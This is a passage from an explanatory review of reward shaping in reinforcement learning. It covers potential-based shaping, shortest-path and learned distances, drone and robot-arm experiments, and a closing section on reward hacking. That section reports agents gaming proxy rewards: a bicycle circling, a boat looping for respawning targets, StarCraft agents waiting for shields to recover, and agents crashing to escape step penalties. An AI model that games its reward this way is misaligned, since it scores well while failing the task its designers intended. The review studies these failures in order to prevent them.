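The agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again, which takes six actions and earns up to 0.118. Repeating this forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return from reaching the goal. The trained agents looped in almost every test attempt. They also had the lowest death rate on the lava task, 7.7%, so a designer who compared only death rates would have preferred them.

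With the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs never learned the wall task with the narrow view, which accounts for the low average of 0.65 in the table. The other seven did well. All ten runs without shaping and all ten with the straight-line potential learned the task.

The agents in the failed runs moved in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was the small bonus that a negative potential gives for every step, such as the 0.7 for bumping into the wall at (2,3). Without discounting, attempts that ran out of time in these runs collected 2.51 to 2.77 points, while attempts that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14.

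Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. This turned the bonus for standing still into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still never learned. The shift also made the agent lose a potential of 0.92 when it entered the goal, which almost cancelled the true reward of about 0.94 for a fast arrival.

The cause of the loops is unknown. The critic may be unable to estimate the potential from such a narrow view, or the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may distort the shaping. The experiment covers two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, so the loops may be specific to this set-up. They do show that an agent can fail to learn even when the distance has no traps.

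### Shortest paths for fast drones

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance on a much harder task, flying a simulated drone through clutter with a depth camera. Before training, they used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, to calculate the distance to the goal from every point of a three-dimensional grid. At each step, they rewarded the drone for the amount this distance had fallen, or penalized it if the distance had risen, and they capped both the reward and the penalty.

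They then added two safety measures. The first is the barrier-style reward term described earlier, with its penalty capped at 2 per step because unlimited penalties can make the value estimates unstable.

The second is a filter that acts during flight and is not part of the reward. It finds the nearest obstacle point in the current depth image and calculates which accelerations would keep the drone outside a safety radius. If the policy commands any other acceleration, the filter replaces it with the closest of these. The calculation takes about a tenth of a millisecond. In tests, the filter replaced the policy's command at 13% of control steps.

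The table gives the share of successful flights in eight new scenes, from 400 flights for each entry.

| Training reward and filter | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75% | 35.00% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Shortest-path distance | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Shortest-path distance and safety term | 84.50% | 94.00% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
| The same, with the filter in flight | 88.75% | 100% | 75.00% | 47.50% |

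At 9 m/s, the drone trained on straight-line distance failed in all 400 flights, while the one trained on shortest-path distance succeeded in 175. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite this result as evidence for shortest-path distances, but 9 m/s is the speed most favourable to their case. At 3 m/s, the difference is only 10.5 percentage points.

It is less clear why the gap grows with speed. Traps alone would not obviously explain it, since a drone can get stuck in a dead end at any speed. Zhang and colleagues blame the short-sightedness of the straight-line reward. Plausibly, a shortest-path reward favours turning well before an obstacle, which matters more when the drone has less time to react. The success rates are not enough to determine the cause, because they do not separate drones that got stuck from drones that crashed. They also come without any measure of variation between training runs.

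The safety term lowered success at 7 and 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fast drone's momentum makes its safety margin so sensitive to each command that a reward cannot teach the precision needed. The filter recovered the loss at both speeds. The filter considers only the nearest obstacle point, so it can prevent a collision but cannot find the way out of a dead end.

### What a shortest path costs

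The earlier objection that a designer with a map and a planner hardly needs a learner only partly applies to the drone experiment. The map exists only in the simulator, and the trained drone flies with its camera alone. Zhang and colleagues flew the trained policy on a real drone indoors. They also flew a policy trained among sparser obstacles through a forest, at an average of 7 m/s.

Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, also used a map only in training. For each training scene, they calculated once how long the drone would take to reach the goal from every point, then trained the drone to fly in the direction that reduces this time fastest. The drone learned to infer suitable directions from depth images and succeeded in 86% of simulated tests, in scenes with large obstacles and dead ends. A real drone then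 made 20 outdoor flights, covering 589 m at up to 4 m/s without a collision.

The shortest route around a corner touches the corner, so a plain shortest-path distance leads a drone very close to obstacles. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by treating the drone as if it flew more slowly near obstacles, so that the fastest route keeps some distance from them. The distance measure then includes a preference for clearance, and the designer again has to choose how strong that preference should be.

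A planner also has to cover more than one route. Luo and Cai compared rewards based on a single planned path with rewards based on a network of paths through the whole space. In a maze where every path was open, both worked, while a plain distance reward never succeeded. When they blocked some of the doors, the single path led into an obstacle and the success rate with that reward fell to 0. With the network, the success rate stayed close to 100% because the network contained other routes. But each new goal requires a new search of the network, and storing the search results for every possible goal is impractical.

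### Maps made in flight

A drone without a map could build one as it flies. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone that records obstacles from its depth camera and calculates shortest-path distances on the resulting map, treating unexplored cells as open.

They started from AirDreamer, an existing system that trains a drone largely on flights generated by a learned model of the world. AirDreamer uses a straight-line reward, and its failures are consistent with the drone getting stuck behind obstacles. In 53% of the flights that ran out of time, the drone had covered more than a fifth of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than a fifth of the shortest-path distance.

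Replacing the straight-line reward with the shortest-path one lowered the drone's success rate from 59.6% to 51.6%, averaged over three training runs with each reward. Gao and colleagues suspect this happened because the shortest-path reward depended on information that the drone's networks did not receive.

Suppose the agent in the wall grid starts at (2,3) with an empty map, which puts the target 3 moves away. It tries to move right and hits the wall cell at (3,3). The distance on the map rises to 5, because (3,2) and (3,4) still appear open. If the reward is signed progress, the agent receives -2 for this bump. It receives 0 for a second bump, because the map no longer changes. If the agent cannot observe the map, it gets two different rewards for the same action in what looks like the same situation.

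When Gao and colleagues also gave the networks the map and used it in the imagined flights, success rose to 90.3%. The complete system, which also penalises flying in directions the camera cannot see, reached 96.3%. On routes at least twice as long as the straight line, it succeeded in 94.2% of flights, compared with 22.9% for AirDreamer. No version combined the map with the straight-line reward, so much of the improvement may come from remembering where the walls are, and less from the new reward.

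### Distances learned from experience

An agent can also learn a distance from its own movements, without a map. *The Laplacian in RL*, a 2018 paper, treats states as points in a network, with a link wherever the agent can move from one to another. A neural network then learns coordinates for each state so that linked states lie close together. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall can end up far apart in these coordinates, even if they are close in space. In grid worlds with two rooms or a difficult maze, shaping based partly on this distance clearly beat both straight-line shaping and the sparse reward.

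However, a representation that keeps neighbouring states close can still put distant states in the wrong order. In *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found mazes where a state closer to the goal had a larger learned distance than one farther away. The learned distance increased along parts of some routes to the goal, so the shaping penalised correct moves.

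Wang and colleagues correct the distance by rescaling its coordinates, which come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. They divide each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the agent uses all the coordinates, the corrected distance is proportional to the square root of the *commute time*, the average number of steps that a random walk takes to get from one state to the other and back. In practice, a few coordinates were enough. Agents reached the same performance in fewer than half as many steps with the corrected distance as with the original.

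Commute time differs from shortest-path distance because a random walk can take a long time to find a narrow gap. A place just beyond the gap may therefore seem very far away even if the route to it is short. Commute time also depends on the recorded moves. If none of them crosses the gap, the data contain no link between the two sides.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, measure distance as travel time instead. A network learns distances that match the number of steps the agent took from each state to each later one in its recorded journeys. These distances depend on the agent's abilities as well as the walls. For a place that the agent failed to reach, the training sets a minimum distance, which is about 1,000 steps in their main configuration.

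This distance is learned only from the travel times of successful journeys, so it ignores how often an action fails. If two actions both reach the target in eight steps when they work, they get the same distance, even if one works every time and the other only once in ten attempts. Bohlinger and Peters therefore use the distance to organise what the network learns, rather than simply training the agent to reduce it. They train separate predictions of when the agent will arrive and how long it will stay near the target. The agent chooses its actions using these predictions, which also take failed attempts into account. On seven simulated walking and maze tasks, their method typically matched the best competing method's final performance with less than a third of the training.

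## When does dense shaping speed up learning?

Dense shaping helps most when the agent would rarely reach the target by chance and the shaping reward ranks nearby states roughly correctly. It can also slow learning, and on some robot-arm tasks a distance reward did worse than a sparse one. The effect depends heavily on the learning algorithm, because some algorithms cannot use certain kinds of shaping information.

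### The first grid worlds

Ng and colleagues tried out potential-based shaping on an open square grid, with the start and the target in opposite corners. Every move cost 1, and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the target therefore advances about 0.8 cells per move, so they estimated the value of a cell as

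Φ₀ = −(Manhattan distance to the target)/0.8

The experiment compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping. Both potentials sped up learning, even though the halved one is far from the true values. The average reward for a single move made away from the edges helps explain why.

| Potential | Move toward the target | Move away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
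| ½Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent can't tell which of the two moves is better until it has learned something about the cells they lead to. Shaping with either potential gives the better move a higher immediate reward.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 comes from assuming the agent is halfway to its next flag. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18, rises by 4 with each flag, and rises by 2 at the goal. This potential sped up learning even though it contains no information about where the next flag is, and a more carefully tuned estimate helped more.

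Both tasks suit shaping well. The first grid has no walls, so the Manhattan distance to the goal is the length of the shortest path, and the potential only has to account for moves that go in an unintended direction.

### How a hint shrinks the search

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, attribute the benefit of shaping to a smaller search. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm for small environments that keeps an optimistic estimate of every action's value. It adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and lowers the estimate as evidence comes in. Without shaping, it may have to visit nearly every state to learn which are useless.

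The hint is a rough guess at each state's optimal value. Gupta and colleagues assume that the optimal value is at most β times the guess, so a β near 1 means a good guess. Their modified algorithm caps its estimate for each state at β times the guess. It also shrinks the exploration bonus where the guess is low.

To see what the cap does, suppose the wall grid also had a long dead-end corridor leading left from the start. With γ = 0.9, the best route from the start is worth 0.478, so an optimistic learner has a reason to explore the corridor only as long as it might contain something better. The table gives the highest possible value of the cell j steps into the corridor, and the number of cells the learner explores before the discounted value drops below 0.478.

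| What the cap is based on | Highest possible value of cell j | Corridor cells explored |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1 | 7 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.9³⁺ʲ | 2 |
| Shortest-path distance | 0.9⁷⁺ʲ | 0 |

The Manhattan distance ignores the wall, but it still saves most of the work in the corridor.

The main result bounds *regret*, the total return that the learner loses over all its attempts by acting suboptimally. For ordinary UCBVI, the bound grows with the square root of the number of attempts and is larger when there are more states. With the hint, only the states that the hint cannot rule out contribute to this square-root term. The other states add a term that grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

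The hint rules out an action if its capped value is clearly below the optimal value of the state where the agent takes it. It rules out a state if every path to that state uses such an action. This test is cautious enough that it would not rule out any of the corridor based on the Manhattan distance, although the learner in the example turns back after two cells.

How much a hint saves also depends on the layout. On the wall grid, even a perfect hint doesn't rule out any cells, because every cell lies on one of the eighteen shortest routes. In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues found that the hint saved a lot when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, and much less when there was only one corridor. The cap usually contributed more than the smaller bonus.

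This is only indirect evidence about ordinary shaping, because the algorithm uses the hint to limit its estimates and never adds it to the reward. In the simulations, the hint was also each state's true optimal value multiplied by a random factor, and a designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent.

### How far ahead a learner has to look

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, linked the benefit of shaping to the "reward horizon", roughly how far ahead an agent must look to choose well. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, developed a related measure and tested it on 155 tasks from video games and grid worlds. The tasks have no randomness, and the researchers listed every state of each task to calculate exact values.

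The measure comes from a deliberately simple algorithm. At each point in the episode, it tries every sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with random moves until the episode ends, repeats this m times, and averages the returns. Then it fixes the first action of the best sequence and goes on to the next point.

The *effective horizon* is

H = k + log_A(m)

where A is the number of available actions and m is just large enough for the algorithm to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The definition uses whichever k gives the lowest H. For episodes of T steps, the algorithm needs T² × Aᴴ steps of experience, so with four actions, raising H by 1 makes training four times as long.

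In the wall grid with the sparse reward and a limit of eight moves, the algorithm needs about 500 random attempts for each action when k = 1 and ties are broken at random. The effective horizon H is therefore at most 1 + log₄(500), or about 5.5, which is below the episode length of 8. If each correct move had its own reward, H would stay small even in much longer episodes.

H also stays small if the agent receives all those separate rewards together at the end, because the simple algorithm compares whole returns and the timing of rewards within an attempt doesn't affect them. Timing can matter for the many other algorithms that have to work out which earlier action led to a reward. This result therefore need not conflict with the laser experiment described earlier, where delaying a reward made learning worse.

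In 104 of the 155 tasks, the best action was the one with the highest average return when the agent moved at random afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Across the tasks PPO solved, predictions based on the effective horizon correlated at 0.81 with the number of steps it needed.

Laidlaw and colleagues then made 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks. Their potentials were minus the distance to the goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up. The predicted and actual changes in training time correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. A simpler measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70).

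The changes were mostly modest, typically a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. These figures cover only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so they exclude any task where shaping determined whether the algorithm succeeded.

### Learners that gain nothing from an exact potential

As shown earlier, exact potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return of every complete attempt from the same state, so an algorithm that compares only complete attempts learns nothing from the shaping, however good the potential is. The simple algorithm above would still need its 500 attempts per action.

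Laidlaw and colleagues give a shaping reward of Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) and don't set Φ to 0 when time runs out. An attempt that ends near the goal therefore scores higher than one that ends far away, and even an algorithm that compares whole returns can use this difference. But as explained earlier, the leftover potential can also change which behaviour is best.

Exact shaping can help algorithms that learn from short stretches of experience and estimate the later rewards. Q-learning uses one step. PPO, with commonly used settings, weights each later step about 94% as much as the one before, so its updates depend mainly on the next 17 steps or so. Shaping matters while the estimates are still poor. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, its estimates cancel the potential, and shaping no longer affects which actions look better than expected.

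With a very good potential, the agent hardly has to look ahead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) describes an earlier project that used values calculated in simulation to train a cart to balance a pole. The learner could use a discount factor of 0, so it considered only the immediate reward. When the values were too inaccurate, it needed a higher discount factor.

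### Robot arms that did better with a sparse reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) introduced hindsight experience replay, the goal-relabelling method mentioned earlier, in a paper of that name. They trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide, and lift objects. The arm learned the tasks with a sparse reward and relabelled goals, but it learned none of them when the reward was based on the object's distance to its target, with or without relabelling.

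The arm sometimes learned not to touch the object, because an arm that cannot yet push accurately often moves the object the wrong way and loses reward. The pixel-copying agent described earlier gave up for the same reason.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert et al., 2018) also found that goal relabelling worked better with a sparse reward than with a dense distance reward on tasks for Fetch, a robot arm. The paper suggests two reasons. A distance reward requires the critic to learn a complicated function, especially when the target includes a rotation. It also favours particular strategies, which may not be the best ones. For example, an arm may need to get a good grip on an object before moving it, but the distance reward favours moving it at once.

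These experiments compared dense rewards with a sparse reward combined with relabelling. Relabelling counts a failed attempt as a success at reaching a different target, so the learner gets useful feedback long before it reaches a target the designer chose.

### The same tasks with a potential

Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, returned to this set of tasks to see whether the form of the reward had caused the trouble. They used four tasks for the Fetch arm and eight in which a robot hand turns or moves a block, an egg, or a pen. All their agents used relabelled goals. The structure of their critic network makes its values behave like distances, so that going from A to B through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly, though the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A.

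The agent receives −1 at each step until it reaches the goal. If it needs L more steps, its return is −(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ). Valieva and Banerjee used the same formula as a potential, replacing L with d/η, where d is the distance to the goal and η is the distance the agent covers in a step. They proved that the shaped values still behave like distances if the potential is never lower than the optimal value, which holds when d/η never overestimates the number of steps left. The Manhattan distance on the wall grid meets this condition because no route is shorter than it.

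They tried two measures of distance, one Euclidean and one based on the angle between the current position and the goal, each treated as a vector. They also tried a potential that uses the Euclidean distance without converting it to steps, and the tasks' standard dense reward, which penalizes the agent at every step for its distance from the goal. The table compares each with the sparse reward over five training runs.

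| Reward | Tasks significantly better | Tasks significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Potential from the angle, converted to steps | 4 of 12 | 0 |
| Potential from Euclidean distance, converted to steps | 1 of 12 | 0 |
| Potential taken directly from Euclidean distance | None reported | 6 of 12 |
| Standard dense reward | 0 | 12 of 12 |

The last row is consistent with the 2018 result. The first two rows show that a dense reward can work with relabelled goals. The third shows that learning can still be slow when the shaping is potential-based.

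Valieva and Banerjee conjecture that a potential that meets their condition can only help, but their own data give mixed support. With a different critic, the angle-based potential improved results on four tasks but made them significantly worse on one, which they attribute to not having adjusted η for that critic. How often a potential meets the condition also does not predict the results very well. By their estimate, the direct potential met it 56% of the time when the hand had to move and turn an egg, and learning got worse. When the arm only had to reach a point, the potential met it just 9% of the time, and learning did not get significantly worse.

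It is also hard to know why the angle-based potential did best. They capped the critic's targets only for that potential, and in the simulations by Gupta and colleagues, capping was the more useful part of the hint. They also chose η by comparing results on the same tasks. They write the potential as a function of the state and action, but their printed algorithm leaves out the correction that action-dependent potentials need.

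### A constant cost for every step

A designer can also ignore distance and give the agent the same negative reward for each step until it reaches the target. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan et al., 2024) compared this reward with dense ones. Agents trained with the constant penalty learned better policies, and sometimes scored higher than the dense-reward agents even when both were measured by the dense reward. With the constant penalty, four kinds of real robot learned from camera images within two to three hours.

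The method only works if the untrained policy reaches the goal now and then, and the researchers found that how often it does so is a good early sign of whether training will succeed. This is probably the main reason their result differs from results in a maze or a lava grid, where an untrained agent may almost never reach the goal.

A constant penalty can also improve exploration. It makes initial estimates of 0 too high, which encourages the agent to try other moves.

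### Shifting a potential

Adding a constant c to the potential Φ everywhere except in terminal states has a similar effect. Every move before the last earns (1 − γ)c less, and the last move earns c less. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the penalty is 1 for each move before the last and 10 for the last. The discounted penalties add up to exactly 10 on every route, so the best route stays the same. A true step penalty doesn't include this larger penalty at the end, so it makes shorter routes better.

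The final charge can cause trouble, as in the wall experiment described earlier, where it almost cancelled the reward for arriving.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how a shift can make shaping more effective without changing the learner's initial estimates. They tested this in grid worlds and on two standard control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They also showed that the benefits of a shift are limited.

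The wall grid illustrates such a limit. Suppose Φ = c − d, where d is the Manhattan distance, and γ is still 0.9. If the agent stands still at distance d, its shaping reward is −0.1(c − d). If it moves one cell closer, the shaping reward is 0.9 − 0.1(c − d), except on the final move. Ideally, the shaping reward should always be negative for standing still and positive for moving closer.

The first requirement means that c must be larger than 6, the greatest distance on the grid. The second means that c must be below 11, or the agent loses reward even when it approaches from two cells away. Any c between 6 and 11 satisfies both, but no shift can do so on a grid with distances of 11 or more. Raising γ to 0.99 moves this limit to 101.

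### Scaling a potential

In theory, multiplying a potential by any constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But a large potential can make it harder for a learner whose estimates contain errors to tell actions apart. Suppose the potential is −w times the Manhattan distance, where w is a weight. At (2,3) on the wall grid, with γ = 0.9, the shaped values are as follows.

| Weight w | Best move | Bumping into the wall | Difference |
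|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.831 | 0.778 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 3.531 | 3.478 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 30.531 | 30.478 | 0.17% |

The best move is always better by 0.053, but with a shaping weight of 10, a 1% error in either move's estimated value can make the worse move look better. If the weight is very small, the shaping reward is too weak to help.

Jeon and colleagues tested the effect of changing reward weights on a much larger problem. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled joints to run at commanded speeds. A basic set of rewards covered speed, turning, smooth movement, and falls. They then added three terms for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 m, and suitable leg joint angles. In one version, the robot received these terms directly at every step, while in another the terms served as potentials, so it received only the change from one step to the next. These terms measure closeness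 to a posture, but distance to a place can be used in the same two ways.

Over ten training runs each, all three versions, including the one with only the basic rewards, reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended with slightly higher basic rewards, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. Its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the basic rewards alone.

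Potential-based and direct reward terms differed most clearly when the weight of each term was varied from a tenth to ten times its original value. The potential-based terms gave fairly consistent results. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot favored posture and followed its commands less well. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful because a running robot has to lean and sway.

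The potential-based terms may have been easy to tune partly because they were so small compared with the main terms. The two main terms, for speed and turning, can earn the robot up to 15 points per step, or up to 1,500 points over time with a discount factor of 0.99. A potential that ranges from 0 to 1 can add at most 1 point over an episode, or 10 points at ten times the weight. A direct term with a weight of 5 can add 500 points over time, and ten times that weight would make it larger than the main terms.

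The small terms still improved the robot's movement. With only the basic rewards, robots tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. They probably learned this stance because it kept them from falling early in training. Both kinds of added term corrected it. The direct terms held the body at an average height of 0.596 m, close to the 0.6 m the designers had picked by hand, while the robot with the potential-based terms ran at 0.639 m.

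Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping terms because training was unstable with it. They acknowledge that this gives up the exact guarantee.

### Using the agent's own estimates

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which the agent is already trying to estimate. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses a multiple of the agent's current value estimate as the potential, so the designer does not have to supply one. The method provably converges when the agent stores its values in a table, and it sped up training on Atari games.

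If the multiple is 0.5, the estimates settle at two thirds of the optimal values. Shaping subtracts the potential, here half the estimate, from the optimal value, so the estimate plus half of itself must equal the optimal value. All the values shrink by the same factor, so the best actions stay the same.

On the wall grid, this method could not help the agent find the target for the first time, because if its estimates start at 0, the potential is also 0 until the first reward arrives. After that, the method can help the agent make better use of the reward, but only outside information, such as a distance, could have helped the agent reach the target sooner.

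### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the tasks have different true rewards. In the lava grid, shaping based on the shortest path helped agents find an opening that they otherwise often missed. The humanoid already received informative rewards at every step, so a potential could add much less.

The form of the dense reward also matters. On the twelve manipulation tasks, penalizing the agent for its Euclidean distance to the goal made learning worse every time, while a potential based on the same distance, converted to steps, never significantly harmed it. Because the learner and goals were the same, this is better evidence than a comparison between a grid world and a robot arm, although converting the distance to steps also changed its scale.

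A potential based on straight-line distance can still lead the agent into a trap, and the drone and maze results show that a better distance measure can matter more than a denser reward. In manipulation tasks, even an accurate distance may discourage an agent that has not yet learned to handle the object.

Some results remain unexplained, including why agents looped on the wall task. It is also unclear how much of the angle-based potential's performance came from the cap on its critic. Valieva and Banerjee used relabelled goals in all their manipulation experiments, so their results do not show whether the same potentials would help more without relabelling. Testing each combination of potential, cap, and relabelling on the same tasks would answer the last two questions.

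## How do agents earn shaping reward without doing the task?

An agent can learn quickly and collect a lot of reward without ever doing the task. If shaping changes which behaviour is best, the combined reward becomes a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what the designer wants but differs from it. An agent engages in *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, when it gains proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true reward.

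Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such behaviour to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. The algorithm did what it was designed to do, which is find reward. The designer's mistake may be in the reward formula, the rule for ending an episode, a sensor or the simulator, and each needs a different fix.

### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 m away. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding toward the target and received no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point instead of going to the target. Ng and colleagues used this case to explain why shaping should also penalise moves in the wrong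 direction.

If an agent earns one point for every metre it gains on the target and loses none for moving away, it can keep earning points by riding in circles. Each lap of radius r brings it 2r metres closer and then takes it 2r metres back, over a path of 2πr metres. That earns 1/π, or about 0.32 points, per metre ridden, whatever the radius. Riding straight to the target earns 1 point per metre but stops at 1,000 points. After about 3.1 km, circling has earned the same total, and it continues to earn more.

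With discounting, the circle is better only if the agent looks more than about 2.6 km ahead, so the points alone may not explain what the bicycle did. It also had to balance. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of cases that Krakovna keeps, describes the loop as physically stable, and a learner that cannot yet hold a straight line may settle on a circle because it doesn't fall over there. (The list puts the circle around the target, while Randløv and Alstrøm put it around the start. In this simplified version, a perfect circle around the target would earn nothing, because the distance would never change.)

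A one-sided progress reward allows a similar loop on the wall grid. An agent moving back and forth between (1,3) and (2,3) earns 1 every two moves, while the eight-move route earns 6, plus 1 for arriving, and ends the episode.

| Behaviour from the start | Total after 8 moves | Total after 15 moves | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-move route | 7 | 7 | 4.46 |
| Shuttling forever | 4 | 8 | 5.26 |

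The route looks better in a short test, but the shuttle overtakes it on move 15. If the designer keeps this bonus and γ = 0.9, the arrival reward must exceed about 3.74 for arriving to be the best choice from every cell, including those beside the target. The MiniGrid agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with a one-sided progress reward looped in this way.

### Targets that come back

An agent can also learn to loop when the reward does not depend on distance. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

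The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best behaviour. The bicycle had to move away from its goal before it could earn the same reward again, but the boat's targets reappeared on their own. Counting each target only once per race would have prevented the boat from collecting the same points repeatedly, much as rewarding an agent only when it reaches a new shortest distance to its goal does.

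*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) retells the boat's story as one of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them directly from the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled if the course had lacked the lagoon or the targets had been placed slightly differently. A designer therefore cannot judge the reward without also looking at the map.

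In another account, teams of agents fought small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They earned reward for damaging enemy units' health or shields, and the designers expected them to destroy the enemy. But Protoss units, which belong to one of the game's races, have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to spare these units, wait for the shields to recover and then damage the shields again.

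This is like rewarding an agent for approaching a target without penalizing it for moving away, with the enemy's remaining strength in place of distance. The team gained reward when that strength fell and lost none when it rose. Subtracting reward for every point the shields recovered would have removed the incentive to wait.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes two robots that earned reward by repeating movements instead of doing their tasks. A soccer robot given a shaping reward for touching the ball learned to reach it and vibrate against it as fast as possible. Another robot was rewarded for staying on a marked path that it was supposed to follow. It could only turn left, turn right or drive forward, apparently to prevent it from reversing, but it learned to move slowly backwards by alternating left and right turns. It went back along a straight section instead of following the path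 round a bend.

### Checking a maze reward for a loop

A penalty for retreating does not always close the loop, because the penalty can be too small for the ground the agent gives up. Hu, Zhou and Ho (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots*, provide a reward that can be checked for this. Their simulated wheeled robot crosses a maze 10 m on a side. One network chooses subgoals up to 1 m away, and another drives the robot to them. The second network receives:

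- −500 for a collision, which also ends the episode
- 100 for reaching the subgoal
- 20d for a step that brings the robot d metres closer
- −8 for any other step

The robot's penalty for retreating is 8, however far it retreats. If it could move x metres toward the subgoal in one step and x metres back in the next, it would gain 20x − 8 per round trip, which is positive when x is above 0.4 m.

The robot's top speed is 0.22 m/s, so a step would have to last more than 1.8 seconds. Hu and colleagues do not give the length of a step, but they allow 100 steps to reach a subgoal that the robot could drive straight to in under five seconds. With steps that long, the limit would be more than three minutes, which would be oddly long for such a short drive.

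The robot also cannot reverse, since its speed ranges from 0 to 0.22 m/s, so it would have to turn round, with a penalty of 8 for every step spent turning. It could drive in circles like the bicycle, but on a large circle the gains would outweigh the penalties only if a step lasted more than about 2.9 seconds. The reward formula therefore allows the loop, but this robot almost certainly cannot exploit it.

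An agent could cross the 0.4 m threshold if someone reused the formula with a different robot or different units. A drone that makes five decisions a second would reach it at 2 m/s, because it would travel 0.4 m between decisions. If a programmer measured d in centimetres, the threshold would fall to 0.4 cm, which even the original robot covers in a fiftieth of a second.

The flat penalty of 8 points per step also applies when the robot turns on the spot or stands still. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds, turning round at the robot's top rate of 1 radian per second takes about 16 steps and loses about 125 points, while driving a metre closer to the subgoal earns only 20. Without discounting, standing still for 63 steps loses 504 points, more than a collision. With Hu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, standing still becomes worse than a collision after 98 steps.

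An agent that expects to be stuck for longer than that would score higher by driving into a wall at once. Yet two agents in the same study, which used simpler methods without subgoals, got stuck and did not do this. Neither ever reached the farthest of three targets, and their average scores there were −2,886 and −1,478, whereas an immediate crash would have scored about −500. Since an episode can include only one collision, they must have averaged at least 298 and 122 penalised steps. The complete system reached the same target in 71% of attempts, so the incentive to crash did not prevent it from learning the task.

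### Crashing to end the penalties

The incentive to crash is easier to see on the wall grid. Suppose the agent receives minus its Manhattan distance to the target after every move, and hitting the wall brings a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. The designer expects the agent to hurry to the target and avoid the wall.

The agent can step to (2,3), for a reward of −3, and then hit the wall, for a total of −13. The best safe route has a total reward of −22, as calculated earlier. The agent does better by crashing on its second move because the safe route penalizes it for six more moves.

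Without discounting, an arrival bonus above 9 makes the route return more than crashing. With γ = 0.9, crashing returns −12 and the route −17.25 before any bonus. The bonus must then exceed about 11, because it comes at the end of the route and is discounted. With neither a bonus nor discounting, the wall penalty would have to exceed 19 to make the route better than crashing.

A bonus that works on a small map can fail on a larger one. In a straight corridor with the target 20 cells away, the agent gets a total penalty of 19 + 18 + … + 1, or 190, for walking to the target. The penalty for hitting the side wall immediately is still 10, so the bonus would now have to exceed 180.

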